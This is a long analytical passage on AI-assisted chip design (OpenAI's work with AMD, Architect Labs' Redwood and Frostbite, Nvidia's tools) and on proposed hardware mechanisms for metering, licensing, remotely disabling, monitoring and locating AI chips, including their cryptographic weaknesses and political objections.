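How much of the speed came from AI is unclear. OpenAI credits close cooperation between its hardware and software teams, Broadcom's expertise and its own models, but does not say how much each contributed. All About Circuits reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said the degree to which the models had compressed the schedule "was very surprising to us", which is an impression rather than a measurement. Shan and colleagues take the schedule as evidence that AI speeds up chip design, though they also mention heavy spending, pragmatic decisions and a very able team. Separating these causes would require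 designing a comparable chip without the models, which nobody is likely to pay for.

### AMD's blocks and the optional counters

OpenAI's work with AMD gives a cleaner comparison because the models changed blocks that already existed. They rewrote the RTL code for parts of AMD's flagship GPU that AMD had already optimised heavily, and improved a combined measure of power, performance and area by up to 14%, 凤凰网 reports. OpenAI says that this took less than five months and matches about a year of normal progress. On blocks of AMD's next flagship CPU, the gains were in single digits. The 14% is the best result for any block, and improving a few blocks does not improve the whole GPU by the same amount.

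AMD has put some of the RTL code that language models rewrote into a design it recently sent for manufacture, and some into the production files for later versions. The code is therefore on its way into chips that AMD sells to other companies. After each change, the models used Synopsys software to check that the block still did the same job.

OpenAI also tested its models on two small open-source processors, PicoRV32 and Ibex. In one task, a model received the existing RTL code and had to make the processor faster. In the other, it received only a written specification and had to write the processor from scratch. The company scored 9,881 runs across five models. When each run had a budget of about 112,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), GPT-6.2 Astra had the best average score for improving existing code on both processors. On PicoRV32, it scored about twice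 as high as GPT-6 Astra, an earlier model.

All five models scored higher when they started from the specification, but they may not have written better processors. OpenAI points out that a model starting from scratch could leave out features of the original processor, such as some additional instructions and the performance counters. It wants future tests to include stricter functional requirements, area limits, and timing checks after physical synthesis.

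A performance counter is a small circuit that counts events, such as the instructions a processor has completed. It takes up area without making the processor faster. A compute meter would have the same drawback in any test that rewards only speed. The test allowed the models to omit counters. An engineer who wanted to keep a meter through this kind of optimisation would have to list it among the required functions and check that it was still there. The checks on AMD's blocks would probably catch a missing counter if the counter was part of the behaviour being compared.

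### Redwood

Architect Labs, a start-up in Palo Alto, gave AI a much larger share of the work. In August it announced Redwood, an AI chip for robots, drones and other devices with limited power. Two human architects wrote the specification. The company says its AI system then took less than two weeks to write all of the RTL code, the verification environment, the formal checks, the firmware, the drivers and the programs that carry out the chip's calculations. According to the company's paper, translated into Chinese in 凤凰网's *一颗完全由AI设计的芯片，全球首款* (2026), no human worked on anything below the specification.

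No fab has made Redwood yet. A small version, Redwood Nano, runs on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture to test a design before having it made. In the third week of the project, Redwood Nano ran a language model with 0.6 billion parameters, and the company says it can now run models with several billion.

This is a serious test of the logic. At Redwood Nano's speed of 250 megahertz, the design goes through a billion clock ticks every four seconds, far more than engineers could simulate in that time. The test does not cover the layout that a fab would need or the finished silicon, and the performance claims depend on both. Architect Labs projects that a Redwood chip made with Samsung's 8-nanometre technology would have 1.75 times the throughput of Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano and use 1.9 times less power. Redwood's figures are estimates based on FPGA measurements,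 while the Jetson's come from a real chip.

The Redwood paper also reports that only 14% of the industry's chip projects succeed with their first silicon, the lowest share in almost twenty years, and that 75% run late. Yet companies that sell design software report that AI has made some design and verification work up to ten times more productive. The paper concludes that AI has sped up individual tasks without visibly improving whole projects, and argues that a system that handles the entire process would do better. The Redwood design can't fully support that argument until someone manufactures it.

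### What coverage measures

Architect Labs reports that every block of Redwood, and the chip as a whole, reached more than 95% code and functional coverage. It also says that the first version to move from simulation to the FPGA contained no bugs.

Coverage measures how much of a design the tests exercised. Code coverage is the share of the RTL code that ran at least once during testing, counted in lines, branches and similar items. For functional coverage, engineers list situations the chip should be able to handle and measure the share that came up in at least one test. For a licence circuit, the list might include "the licence lapses during a calculation" and "power returns when no licence is stored". Neither measure shows that the circuit responded correctly, so separate checks are needed for that.

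Suppose the specification requires a chip to run slowly after a power cut until it receives a new licence, and the AI system omits this rule when it writes the code. Code coverage can still reach 100%, because it counts only lines that exist. Functional coverage will reveal the omission only if the power cut is on the list of situations to test. For Redwood, the AI system wrote both the code and the verification environment, which normally includes that list.

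In a block with 10,000 coverage items, 95% coverage leaves 500 untested. If 50 of the block's items belong to a licence circuit, all 50 could be among those untested. A regulator would therefore need the coverage figure for the licence circuit itself and the list of situations used to calculate it.

Architect Labs says it can regenerate, recheck and redeploy the hardware within 48 hours of a change to the specification, except for some whole-chip runs that depend on the speed of the EDA tools. This would make it easier to fix a faulty licence circuit, but it would also mean that an inspector's approval of one version could be out of date two days later.

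### Frostbite

In November the company let AI choose the architecture as well. Architect Labs' *Introducing Frostbite* (2026) describes a general-purpose processor with a new instruction set, the set of basic commands a processor can execute. As it runs, a conventional processor has to detect which instructions depend on one another. Frostbite instead represents a program as a network of nodes and computes by rewriting connected pairs. The pairs never overlap, so the processor can rewrite them in any order or all at once.

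One example is the puzzle of placing five queens on a five-by-five board. Solving it takes 3,183 rewrites, but the longest chain of rewrites that must happen in order is only 262 steps, so on average about twelve rewrites can happen at the same time.

AI agents began by reading research papers and comparing rough models of different architectures. They settled on one concept and described it in a 141-page document. The team deleted the document after the agents had produced the first RTL code, because many of its estimates were far off. The agents then revised the compiler, the instruction set, the RTL code, the verification and the final layout. People still decided what the processor should be good at. They picked 25 test programs and let the agents use ten for tuning, according to TechSpot's *AI agents design new CPU architecture that's over 4x more efficient* (2026).

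Architect Labs reports that Frostbite averaged 4.59 times the performance per watt of a modern processor core across 25 programs. Downing (2026) points out in *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims* that the lead shrinks to 3.83 times on the 15 programs that the agents could not use for tuning, which implies a lead of about six times on the other ten. So the agents partly fitted the design to the programs they could see, though most of the advantage carried over to the rest.

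Other choices also affect the result. The comparison core executes instructions in order, whereas the fastest desktop and server processors reorder them to save time. Three of the test programs follow a standard benchmark but are 1/64 the size of the originals. All the figures come from tests before manufacture.

Some of the hardware ideas in the design surprised Architect Labs' own engineers when they looked at it closely. An outside inspector used to conventional processors would have even more to learn before judging whether a particular circuit belonged there.

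### Design tools and agents

Nvidia, which makes many of the chips that a hardware-enabled mechanism would have to cover, has its own AI tools for designing chips. *How Nvidia Uses AI to Design Chips* describes two of them. NVCell lays out standard cells overnight on one GPU, a job that used to take eight engineers about ten months. Its cells match or beat human designs on area, power and speed. PrefixRL designs arithmetic circuits by reinforcement learning, with a reward for meeting the timing limits while keeping area and power low. Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, called the resulting circuits "bizarre", and one of the adders takes up 25% less area than an equivalent from standard design software.

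Most chip companies will probably buy AI design tools rather than build them. Synopsys and Cadence already sell programs that use reinforcement learning to find the settings in their design software that give the best speed, power and area. Engineers still decide what the chip should do.

Design agents can take over more of the engineer's job because they can edit the code, run the EDA tools and act on the results. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI and Synopsys plan to train such an agent, GPT-Synopsys, to use EDA software as a professional chip engineer would. This is still a plan, so there are no chips to judge the agent by. If it performs well, many more companies could do what OpenAI did with AMD, including some with little experience of checking AI-written code.

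Ricursive Intelligence, founded by AlphaChip's lead authors, has its own chip-design platform. The company's most detailed public results so far concern the language model behind the platform. *Introducing Ripple-65B Preview, a Frontier Open-Weight Model* presents a general-purpose variant of that model, which anyone can download. The company spent $32 million developing and training it. Ripple scored 80.5% on TerminalBench 2.1, which tests work on a computer's command line. Ricursive says this is the best result for any American model with downloadable weights.

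This skill is useful in chip design, where engineers run much of their software from scripts. The announcement includes no results from a chip, and the version that powers the platform remains private. Ripple's score is evidence that Ricursive can train a good coding model, but the quality of the chips its customers might design is still unknown.

### The security circuits

None of these companies has said in its announcements who designed or checked the security parts of its chip, or whether it kept AI away from them. OpenAI's June and August accounts of Jalapeño do not mention a root of trust or attestation, and neither do Shan and colleagues, whose description of the hardware is detailed enough to name the server trays.

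Architect Labs' list of what its AI built for Redwood includes compute engines, an on-chip network and firmware, but no security circuits. According to the Redwood paper, the system loads a program into memory for each small control processor, and a control unit then starts the processor. 凤凰网's translation of this passage includes no step in which the chip checks a signature, as an iPhone does. A demonstration on an FPGA may not need that step, but a chip with an operating licence would.

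Companies rarely discuss security when they launch a chip, so the lack of information isn't evidence that anyone neglected it. Jalapeño's security circuits, if it has them, may have come from Broadcom or ready-made from another supplier. Without that information, a regulator can't infer anything about a licence circuit from the success of an AI-designed multiplier on the same chip.

The companies could probably disclose who or what wrote a licence circuit, who wrote its tests, and whether any engineer read both, without giving away their designs. Architect Labs reported what share of Redwood's RTL code its AI system wrote, and OpenAI reported how much smaller a single multiplier became. Records detailed enough to provide those figures should also contain this information.

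## Proposed designs for metering, licensing and monitoring AI chips

Licence circuits for AI chips are still mostly proposals, as are most other oversight features a regulator might want. The proposals differ in how far they rely on the AI chip itself. A meter that used the chip's own counters would be affected by any mistake an engineer or AI tool had made in them. An electricity meter at the data centre would avoid this problem, but its measurements would be much cruder.

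### Counters already on the chip

Compute metering means counting the operations a chip performs, so that a regulator can receive reports or set a cap. To help with debugging, Nvidia's H100 already counts arithmetic operations, instructions, memory accesses and traffic to other chips. Ansari describes a suggestion from RAND, an American research organisation, to reuse these counters for oversight and add logic that sets a maximum under a licence. In a simple version, the firmware would read a counter at intervals, the chip would sign the reading with its attestation key, and the operator would send the signed reading to the regulator.

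The regulator would have to choose what to count. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists several candidates. Floating-point operations indicate high-accuracy matrix multiplication, traffic between chips indicates training spread over many chips, and clock cycles indicate how busy a chip is. One earlier proposal favoured clock cycles because they are easy to count, relatively hard to falsify and roughly proportional to the operations used in training. But clock cycles don't distinguish training a model from other work, such as simulating the weather. Counting several of these measures would let the regulator check one figure against another.

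A reading from a single chip also tells the regulator very little about a training run. The EU's threshold is 10^25 operations. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10^15 low-precision operations per second, according to Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. At that rate:

10^25 / (2 × 10^15) = 5 × 10^9 seconds, or nearly 160 years

Ten thousand chips would need about six days, and longer in practice because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. The regulator would therefore have to collect readings from thousands of chips, work out which readings belong to the same model, and add them up without counting the same work twice.

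Reusing the counters is the cheapest form of metering because they are already on the chip. It also requires the most trust, since the regulator has to rely on the counter, the firmware that reads it, the signing key and the company that controls all three. Ansari considers it the weakest metering design against a determined opponent, but good enough for domestic regulation where cloud companies cooperate. A regulator may not need the counters in that case, because cloud companies already record each customer's chip-hours for billing. These records don't cover companies that run their own chips, however.

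### Licences that run out

Offline licensing is a form of operating licence that works without a constant network connection. O'Gara and colleagues divide it into a licence, a meter and a throttle, which limits the chip once the licence has run out. It would work roughly like this:

1. The chip's operator asks the licence provider, perhaps a regulator, for permission to do a certain amount of computation.
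2. The provider writes a licence that names the chip, states the amount and has a serial number, and signs it with a private key.
3. The operator loads the licence onto the chip.
4. The chip checks the signature with the provider's public key, which it holds in memory that nobody can rewrite. It also checks that the licence names this chip and that the serial number is new.
5. The meter runs down the allowance as the chip works.
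6. At zero, the chip stops or slows down until the operator loads another licence.

Ansari reports that in RAND's version, an unlicensed chip drops to 1% of its normal performance, so a job that normally takes a day would take more than three months. The chip would still work well enough to test, but it would hardly be worth smuggling.

Intel already sells licences that unlock extra features in its processors, under the name Intel On Demand, but licensing AI chips would require issuing licences on a new scale. Leading AI developers train on more than 100,000 chips, and a cluster of that size would need about 14,000 new licences a day if each lasted a week. Licences with larger allowances would need renewing less often, but a stolen chip would run for longer before it stopped.

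The regulator has to trust the AI chip's meter, its throttle, the memory that holds the public key and the circuit that checks signatures. CNAS would put most of these parts into a hardened security module, which would also stop the chip from running outdated firmware. A firmware version for chips already on sale could be ready sooner, but Petrie and Aarne warn that it would rely on those chips' limited physical security and would probably need the chip company's help.

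### Thousands of off-switches on one chip

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes scattering thousands of small security blocks across the chip, because a single security module would give an attacker a single target. Each block controls a minor but essential function, such as adding numbers or routing data.

The block generates a random number, which the chip's owner passes to whoever authorises use. The authoriser signs a licence for that number and sends it back. The block checks the signature and adds to its allowance, which falls by one with every operation. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops working and the chip's results become useless. The allowance also resets to zero whenever the chip powers on, so the chip is off unless someone keeps authorising it. Petrie chose this design because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a smuggled chip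 in a shielded building.

The blocks would take up very little room. A compact signature circuit needs about 9,000 gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate, and Petrie allows up to 40,000 for the whole block. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, so the overhead for 10,000 blocks is:

10,000 × 40,000 = 400 million transistors

400 million / 80 billion = 0.5%

Ansari thinks the allowance of 40,000 is tight, because experience with smartcards shows that protection against physical attacks also takes up area. But blocks three times as large would still occupy only 1.5% of the chip.

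Supplying the licences could be harder than finding room for the blocks. In one calculation, Petrie assumes a million chips with 1,000 blocks each, and two licences per block per day. The authoriser would have to issue two billion licences a day, or about 23,000 a second. With 10,000 blocks per chip, it would have to issue ten times as many.

The design's main advantage for a regulator is that it doesn't require trust in anything outside the blocks, including the firmware and the network that carries the licences. This narrows the job of checking a chip that AI helped to design. Unlike a whole chip's netlist, a block of 40,000 transistors is small enough for engineers to study closely and perhaps to verify formally. They would also have to confirm that every path through the chip depends on several blocks, which Petrie proposes to do by auditing the layout. A design tool that rearranged data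 paths to save time could accidentally remove this dependence, so each new version of the chip would need another audit.

Having many blocks helps against someone who tampers with them one by one, but not against a mistake in the RTL code, which all 10,000 copies would share. Petrie suggests putting several different block designs on each chip and making more than one physical layout of the main design. By April 2026, nobody had made a chip with these blocks or tested them against physical attacks, according to Ansari.

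### A guarantee processor beside the AI chip

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, would move most of the oversight onto a separate secure processor. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) set out the idea in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, a report for the British government research agency ARIA. Each AI chip, or small group of chips, shares a tamper-proof enclosure with a guarantee processor. Ideally, all data and instructions entering or leaving the AI chip pass through this processor, which can read them.

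Suppose a developer has promised to train a model with fewer than 10^26 operations. It declares in advance what computation it will run. The guarantee processors compare the declaration with the data they observe, count the operations, and exchange their counts in encrypted messages. They then sign a certificate that the total is below the limit. A foreign government can check the certificate without learning the exact total or anything about how the model works.

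The guarantee processor can also enforce rules by blocking work that breaks them. The chip's owner could set these rules, or the firmware could accept only rules that a group of states had signed. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the processor could require an update about every three months and block the AI chip if the owner did not install it.

If sensors in the enclosure detect a break-in, the system wipes its secret keys. It can also permanently disable the AI chip by blowing tiny fuses. For verification alone, an enclosure that makes tampering visible is enough if inspectors check it. A promise about future use needs an enclosure that responds to a break-in, because otherwise the owner could break it openly and keep using the chip.

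A suitable enclosure is difficult to build because it has to let out up to 1,200 watts of heat from a single Nvidia B200 chip and should stay shut for years, even though parts inside may fail. Petrie and Aarne counted only four products with the highest physical security rating under FIPS 140, a US government standard for cryptographic equipment. They think states could probably defeat even the best enclosures available, though at an unknown cost per device.

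A guarantee processor on the only data path suits AI-designed chips mainly because it can treat the AI chip as a black box. If AI tools wrote the chip's RTL code, the regulator doesn't have to understand all of it. The guarantee processor still needs checking, but it can be smaller and slower than the AI chip, and its design can be public. OpenTitan and Caliptra, two open-source designs for roots of trust, are possible starting points. Petrie and Aarne also suggest installing three guarantee processors, each from a different manufacturer, that would compare their results and vote. Inspectors would still need to confirm that the fab had followed the published design.

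A quicker option is to put the guarantee processor in the network card that connects a server to the rest of the data centre. Amazon already uses its own network cards, called Nitro, as a security boundary, and a data centre can replace a card without redesigning the AI chip. But only part of the traffic would pass through the card. An H100 can exchange 900 gigabytes per second with neighbouring chips over Nvidia's direct links, compared with 128 over the connection that leads to the wider network.

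Encrypting the data also takes computing power. Petrie and Aarne estimate about 75 operations per byte, so encrypting all the traffic on an H100's direct links would take:

(900 × 10^9 × 75) / (1.98 × 10^15) ≈ 3% of its computing power

Encrypting all data passing between the chip and its memory would take about 11%. As a rough guide, they would consider an extra 1–2% on total cost a significant burden in ordinary circumstances, 5% if regulations required the system, and 20% if it had high-level backing. Special encryption circuits could reduce the load on the chip but would take up space.

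Petrie and Aarne wanted the hardware ready for large-scale use by 2027, but they estimated that building it into AI chips would take much longer. Changing the leading designs would take one to four years, and the new chips would then take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace older ones in leading AI work. If manufacturers had started in April 2025, when the report came out, they would finish between the end of 2028 and early 2033. The 2027 date therefore depended on adding devices to existing chips. An early prototype takes detailed power measurements, but it is far from the full design.

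Even a perfect guarantee processor could not detect what a result will be used for. For example, searching a program for security flaws takes the same computation whether the user wants to repair the flaws or exploit them.

### Monitoring from outside the chip, and by people

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), which draws partly on 18 interviews with experts, describes six largely independent ways to check that a country is following rules on large-scale AI. It calls these layers and places FlexHEG mainly in the second.

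| Layer | How it works | Main advantage | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features on the chip | The chip signs records of its own work | Gives the most detailed view | Hard to secure, and insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Separate devices sample the data passing between chips | Inspectors can add some versions to existing chips | The strongest versions need redesigned network hardware |
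| Analog sensors | Meters record power use and other physical signs | Inspectors can add them to existing chips | Imprecise, and needs separate trusted computers |
| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations | Needs no new technology | Depends on how many staff are involved, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff | Needs no new technology | Staff may lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | Agencies look for evidence themselves | May work without cooperation | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

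Baker and colleagues consider the on-chip layer the hardest to secure, because the same chip has to run the AI work and report on it. Chip companies compete on speed and release dates, and stronger security can make a chip slower and delay its release. A regulator may also be unable to fix a flaw in the silicon after the chip leaves the factory. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each, for example, would cost $120 billion.

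Analog sensors avoid most of these problems because they don't rely on data reported by the AI chip. The data centre declares what it has computed, and inspectors rerun randomly chosen segments on computers they trust to see whether the results match. They also estimate how much time and power the declared work should have taken, and compare these estimates with the sensor readings.

Suppose a data centre ran 10,000 chips for 30 days, or 300,000 chip-days, and the declared work accounts for 270,000 of them. The missing 30,000 chip-days could be a secret training run or, if the inspectors' estimates are accurate only to within 15%, a measurement error. Baker and colleagues therefore think this kind of monitoring suits rules under which a small amount of undeclared computing is tolerable. The tolerable amount will shrink as better algorithms let developers do more with less hardware.

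The most precise results might require one sensor for every AI chip, which would mean millions of devices. One sensor per rack would be cheaper but less accurate. The trusted computers also pose a diplomatic problem, because the developer doesn't want its model to leak and the inspectors don't want anyone to rig their tests. Baker and colleagues suggest that the inspectors supply and run the computers, while the developer guards the room and controls what information leaves it.

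Electricity meters alone can show that a large computing centre is busy, but not whether it is training AI or running climate or financial models. Ansari found no published study of how often power-based detection raises a false alarm. Programs that also used data on network traffic and chip activity identified AI training with 95% accuracy in one cooperative setting, but nobody had systematically tested them on users who were trying to hide the training.

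The three layers that rely on people need the least preparation. Baker and colleagues propose letting staff confidentially see some of their employer's claims to inspectors and regularly meet the inspectors in person, so that managers could not easily stop a report. Rewards and anonymity might encourage more people to come forward. Interviewers would ask only a narrow set of agreed questions, which should limit what staff reveal about unrelated secrets. It is unclear how well any of this would work against a state that punishes informers.

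Using several layers can greatly reduce the chance of missing a violation. If three layers each missed it half the time, and their failures were unrelated, all three would miss it only one time in eight. But failures can be related, because an on-chip meter and a guarantee processor might use the same signature algorithm or contain circuits from the same AI design tool, while a whistleblower doesn't depend on that algorithm or tool.

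### How soon the designs could be ready

Ansari used a four-point scale. "Currently deployable" means that production systems or working prototypes exist, and "near-term" that the remaining work is engineering rather than basic research. A mechanism that "requires R&D" is technically plausible but has no working prototype, and a "speculative" one has no clear route to being built. These are some of the ratings from April 2026:

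| Mechanism | Rating |
|---|---|
| Cloud companies' usage records | Currently deployable |
| Physical inspection of data centres | Currently deployable |
| Power monitoring | Currently deployable for rough detection, near-term for identifying AI work |
| Remote attestation | Near-term with commercial hardware, requires R&D to withstand states |
| Compute metering on the chip | Requires R&D |
| Licensing that the hardware enforces | Requires R&D |
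| Embedded off-switches | Requires R&D |
| FlexHEG certificates | Requires R&D |
| Remote disablement of chips | Requires R&D technically, speculative politically |
| Joint approval of training runs by several parties | Speculative |

The ratings are one researcher's reading of published work rather than a survey of experts, and secret projects may be further along. The ratings suggest that a regulator could start with records and inspections now but will have to wait for mechanisms that meter or lock the chip itself.

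Chips with these features could take years to become widespread. CNAS estimated in January 2024 that leading companies could develop the on-chip features in 18 months to four years, with physical security as the main technical challenge. Ansari uses this estimate and adds four years for the chips to become widespread, for a total of 5.5 to 8 years, which Ansari rounds to "6 to 8+ years". Both figures come from the same CNAS report, so Ansari's timeline is not independent evidence. Counting from April 2026, widespread use would begin between late 2031 and 2034. Ansari worries that chip manufacturing may by then be less concentrated in a few friendly countries.

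The CNAS estimate also predates the AI systems that now write RTL code and shorten verification. If those systems work as well on security circuits as companies report for arithmetic circuits, the development stage could be shorter. They would do little to shorten the four years after that, which depend on how quickly data centres replace old chips.

Ansari advises governments not to pass laws that assume these mechanisms already exist, and to pay for the research instead.

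### Objections and the proposers' replies

Most of the opposition concerns who would control the chips. A state that could switch off another country's AI chips would have a powerful means of coercion, so countries that import their chips have good reason to resist. Ansari considers the main obstacle to remote disablement political rather than technical.

The usual response is to divide the power among several parties. Petrie and colleagues would require several major states to approve any rule, and Petrie's own proposal would divide control of the signing keys so that no party could issue licences alone. This makes it harder for one government to license forbidden work, but can make it easier to shut chips down. If all five members of a group must sign every licence, any one of them can stop the chips by refusing. If three signatures are enough, it takes three refusals to stop the chips,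 but three members can also authorise work that the other two oppose. A country outside the group has no say under either arrangement.

Baker and colleagues describe a milder version, in which a country issues its own licences from a small set of machines that the other side monitors. The other side sees every licence but can't veto any. This is closer to verification than to control, and countries would probably find it easier to accept.

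Petrie and colleagues also point out that FlexHEG devices need not enforce anything, and argue that devices used only for verification would give states no new coercive power. They concede that a worldwide system for controlling computing power would have "significant potential for abuse", and say that the proposal assumes AI could be as dangerous as nuclear technology. Anyone who doubts this assumption has much less reason to accept the risk of abuse.

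Accidents could also disable chips. If the authoriser lost all its keys, every licensed chip would eventually stop for good. Petrie proposes keeping encrypted backups of the keys in several places, and making licences last for days so that operators can keep running during a network failure. If false alarms from tamper-proof enclosures disabled one chip in a thousand each year, a developer with 100,000 chips would lose 100 a year, worth $3 million at $30,000 each.

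CNAS responds to privacy concerns by arguing that oversight needs neither secret monitoring nor back doors, because verification can keep the user's code and data hidden. FlexHEG takes the same approach, but its guarantee processor needs access to a lot of information to produce a short certificate. The chip's owner therefore needs assurance that the processor passes on nothing but the certificate, which is a major argument for an open-source design. Baker and colleagues suggest keeping network taps and sensors off the internet and physically limiting how much data they can send. Ansari doubts that any design can offer both perfect privacy and perfect verification.

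The performance loss is uncertain because no full system exists to measure. Petrie and Aarne's 3% estimate covers the computing effort that encryption takes, but not the delay from sending all of a chip's traffic through another processor. That delay could matter when thousands of chips have to wait for one another.

### Keys and algorithms that are hard to replace

Licences, attestations and FlexHEG certificates depend on digital signatures. Anyone who could forge these signatures could get chips to accept false licences and regulators to accept false reports, even if the circuits contained no mistakes. Power meters and interviews depend much less on cryptography.

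Petrie's main design builds the authoriser's public key into the circuit. This protects the key from accidental or deliberate changes, but it also means the authoriser cannot replace it. The algorithm that checks the signatures is also permanent. Ansari notes a similar weakness in existing security hardware, where the owner may have to replace the chip when a built-in cryptographic method becomes obsolete.

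On 2 December 2026, the US National Security Agency urged operators of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which uses mathematics chosen to resist quantum computers (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased AI models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards institute.

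The joint statement does not name the affected algorithms, and the companies are not publishing their methods. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who said his company had received a briefing and advised people to assume that the problem covers anything using RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography, two widely used families of algorithms. Petrie's main design uses elliptic-curve signatures. If Prince's advice is right, the design needs a different algorithm before anyone builds it, and the replacement may not fit into 9,000 gates. Discovering the problem after a million chips had shipped would have been far more expensive than changing a design on paper.

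Choosing a newer algorithm doesn't remove the risk. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described researchers using an AI model to find a significant weakness in HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme. They also found a better attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used shared-key encryption method. Neither finding affected systems in use, but a chip designer who had built HAWK into silicon as the safe modern choice would have had to start again. Otto describes the measure of readiness as the ability to switch algorithms, rather than confidence in any one of them.

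Petrie had already proposed using different algorithms in different blocks of the same chip as a hedge. Some would be quantum-resistant, some would use secret keys shared with the authoriser, and some would use no cryptography, only a long list of secret bits that licences gradually reveal. Since each block needs its own valid licence, a weakness in one algorithm would not unlock the blocks that use other algorithms. However, the chip would be more complicated, with more designs to check, and some blocks would contain shared keys or secret bits worth stealing.

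FlexHEG's guarantee processor could receive new algorithms through firmware updates, but it has to check the signature on each update. If the key and algorithm for that check are in read-only memory, no update can change them. Otherwise, their replacements have to reach the chips while the old algorithm is still secure.

Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, and their most critical systems sooner. Replacing a signature circuit in silicon would require redesigning the chips and waiting for the new ones to displace the old, which Petrie and Aarne estimate takes 3.7 to 7.9 years.

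## What location tracking of AI chips shows in practice

Location verification, or checking where a chip is, could be in routine use years before licensing or metering. Chips such as Nvidia's H100 can already sign messages with a key stored in the hardware, so the method mostly needs new software and a network of servers. Researchers have demonstrated it on H100s, and Congress may soon require it or something similar for exported chips. But it gives only an approximate position, and it works only if the chip replies.

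### How a delay limits distance

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), compares three ways to locate a chip. GPS is accurate to within 3 to 100 metres, but it is easy to forge and may not work inside a data centre. Nearby phone masts and wifi routers can place a device to within 50 to 500 metres in a city, but this method relies on insecure infrastructure, and the chip would usually need an antenna. Timing a signal locates a chip only to within 10 to 1,000 km, but it is much harder to fake. IAPS prefers timing because export officials mainly need to know which country a chip is in.

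The timing method works roughly like this:

1. A landmark server, a trusted computer in a known place, sends the chip a random number and starts a timer.
2. The chip signs the number with its private key and sends back the signature.
3. The server stops the timer and checks the signature, as in attestation.
4. The server calculates the greatest distance at which the chip could be.
5. Other servers do the same from other places. The chip must be somewhere that satisfies all the limits.
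6. The operator of the system compares this area with the place where the chip should be.

Suppose that the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds. The signal has gone out and back, so it had 5 milliseconds, or 0.005 seconds, for each direction. Light travels at about 300,000 km per second in a vacuum and about 200,000 km per second in optical fibre, which gives two limits:

Vacuum: 0.005 × 300,000 = 1,500 km

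Fibre: 0.005 × 200,000 = 1,000 km

The safe limit is 1,500 km, because no signal can travel faster than light in a vacuum. The lower limit of 1,000 km holds only if the signal went through ordinary fibre all the way, which the server can't confirm. Radio signals, for example, travel through air at almost the vacuum speed. A regulator who relied on the fibre limit could conclude that a chip 1,200 km away was within 1,000 km.

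The chip will usually be much closer than the limit, because cables rarely run in a straight line, network equipment adds delays, and the chip needs time to sign. If signing took 2 milliseconds, it would add 300 km to the limit. The regulator could subtract this time, but only if it knew the shortest time the chip could take to sign.

These delays can only make a chip look farther away than it is. A fast reply therefore shows that the chip is close to the server, but a slow one may just mean that the network was busy.

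This may be enough for a chip in Malaysia. The nearest part of mainland China is about 2,000 km from Kuala Lumpur, so if a server in Kuala Lumpur receives a valid reply within 13 milliseconds, the chip can't be on the mainland. A chip in a data centre in the same city should easily reply in that time. But if the server and the chip were both 150 km from the Chinese border, the reply would have to arrive within one millisecond to rule out the mainland, and ordinary delays could take that long.

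### Which parts depend on the chip

Most of a location system is outside the chip. ASF and GeoComply's *The Chip Security Act* (2026), co-written by a seller of location checks, describes a system in which the chip's root of trust holds the private key and servers handle the timing.

| Part | Job | Who has to get it right |
|---|---|---|
| Stored private key | Identifies the chip | Chip designers and the factory |
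| Signing circuit | Signs the server's random number | Chip designers |
| Firmware and other software | Handles the request and returns the reply | Mostly the chip company's programmers |
| Landmark servers | Time the reply and check the signature | The operator of the system |
| Register of chips | Lists where each chip should be | Exporters, owners and the regulator |
| Physical inspection | Finds out why a chip has moved or stopped replying | Inspectors |

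Some versions of location tracking rely on the chip for more than its signature. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* quotes a supplier of security processors who suggests that the chip could measure its distance from trusted servers each time it starts, to establish that it is in North America and not in northeast Asia. A regulator would then also have to trust the chip's networking and timing.

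The H100 demonstration tested location checking, not chip design, so its implications for AI-designed chips are an inference. Because outside servers do the timing, most design mistakes would not affect the result. For example, a faulty multiplier or a badly placed memory block doesn't change how long a signal takes to reach Kuala Lumpur.

A mistake in the key storage or the signing circuit that exposed the chip's private key might go unnoticed for years, whereas engineers would notice a circuit that didn't work at all in the first test, because the chip would fail to reply. Once the key was exposed, a valid signature would no longer show which device had replied, so the servers might be timing a different device.

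Engineers would therefore need to check only a small part of an AI-designed chip closely for this purpose. The company could also design that part without AI tools, or reuse a circuit from an earlier chip. A compute meter leaves less room for these approaches, because it has to observe the AI work accurately as well as sign a report about it.

### CSET's assessment

The most thorough recent study is *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). It assesses whether each tracking method is verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable.

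In *Should We Track AI Chips?* (CSET and Tavenner, 2026), Jacob Feldgoise discusses a report he co-wrote that considered physical inspections, inspections by post or video, inventory software and several kinds of geolocation. Only physical inspections and timed signals, which CSET calls ping-based location verification, met all four of the report's criteria. The other methods fell short on security, and some also fell short on accuracy or verifiability.

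The smuggler passed an inspection in Malaysia and then sent the chips on to China. Even an accurate inspection can be out of date a week later, so it matters that location checks can be repeated. Servers can send another signal every day at little extra cost.

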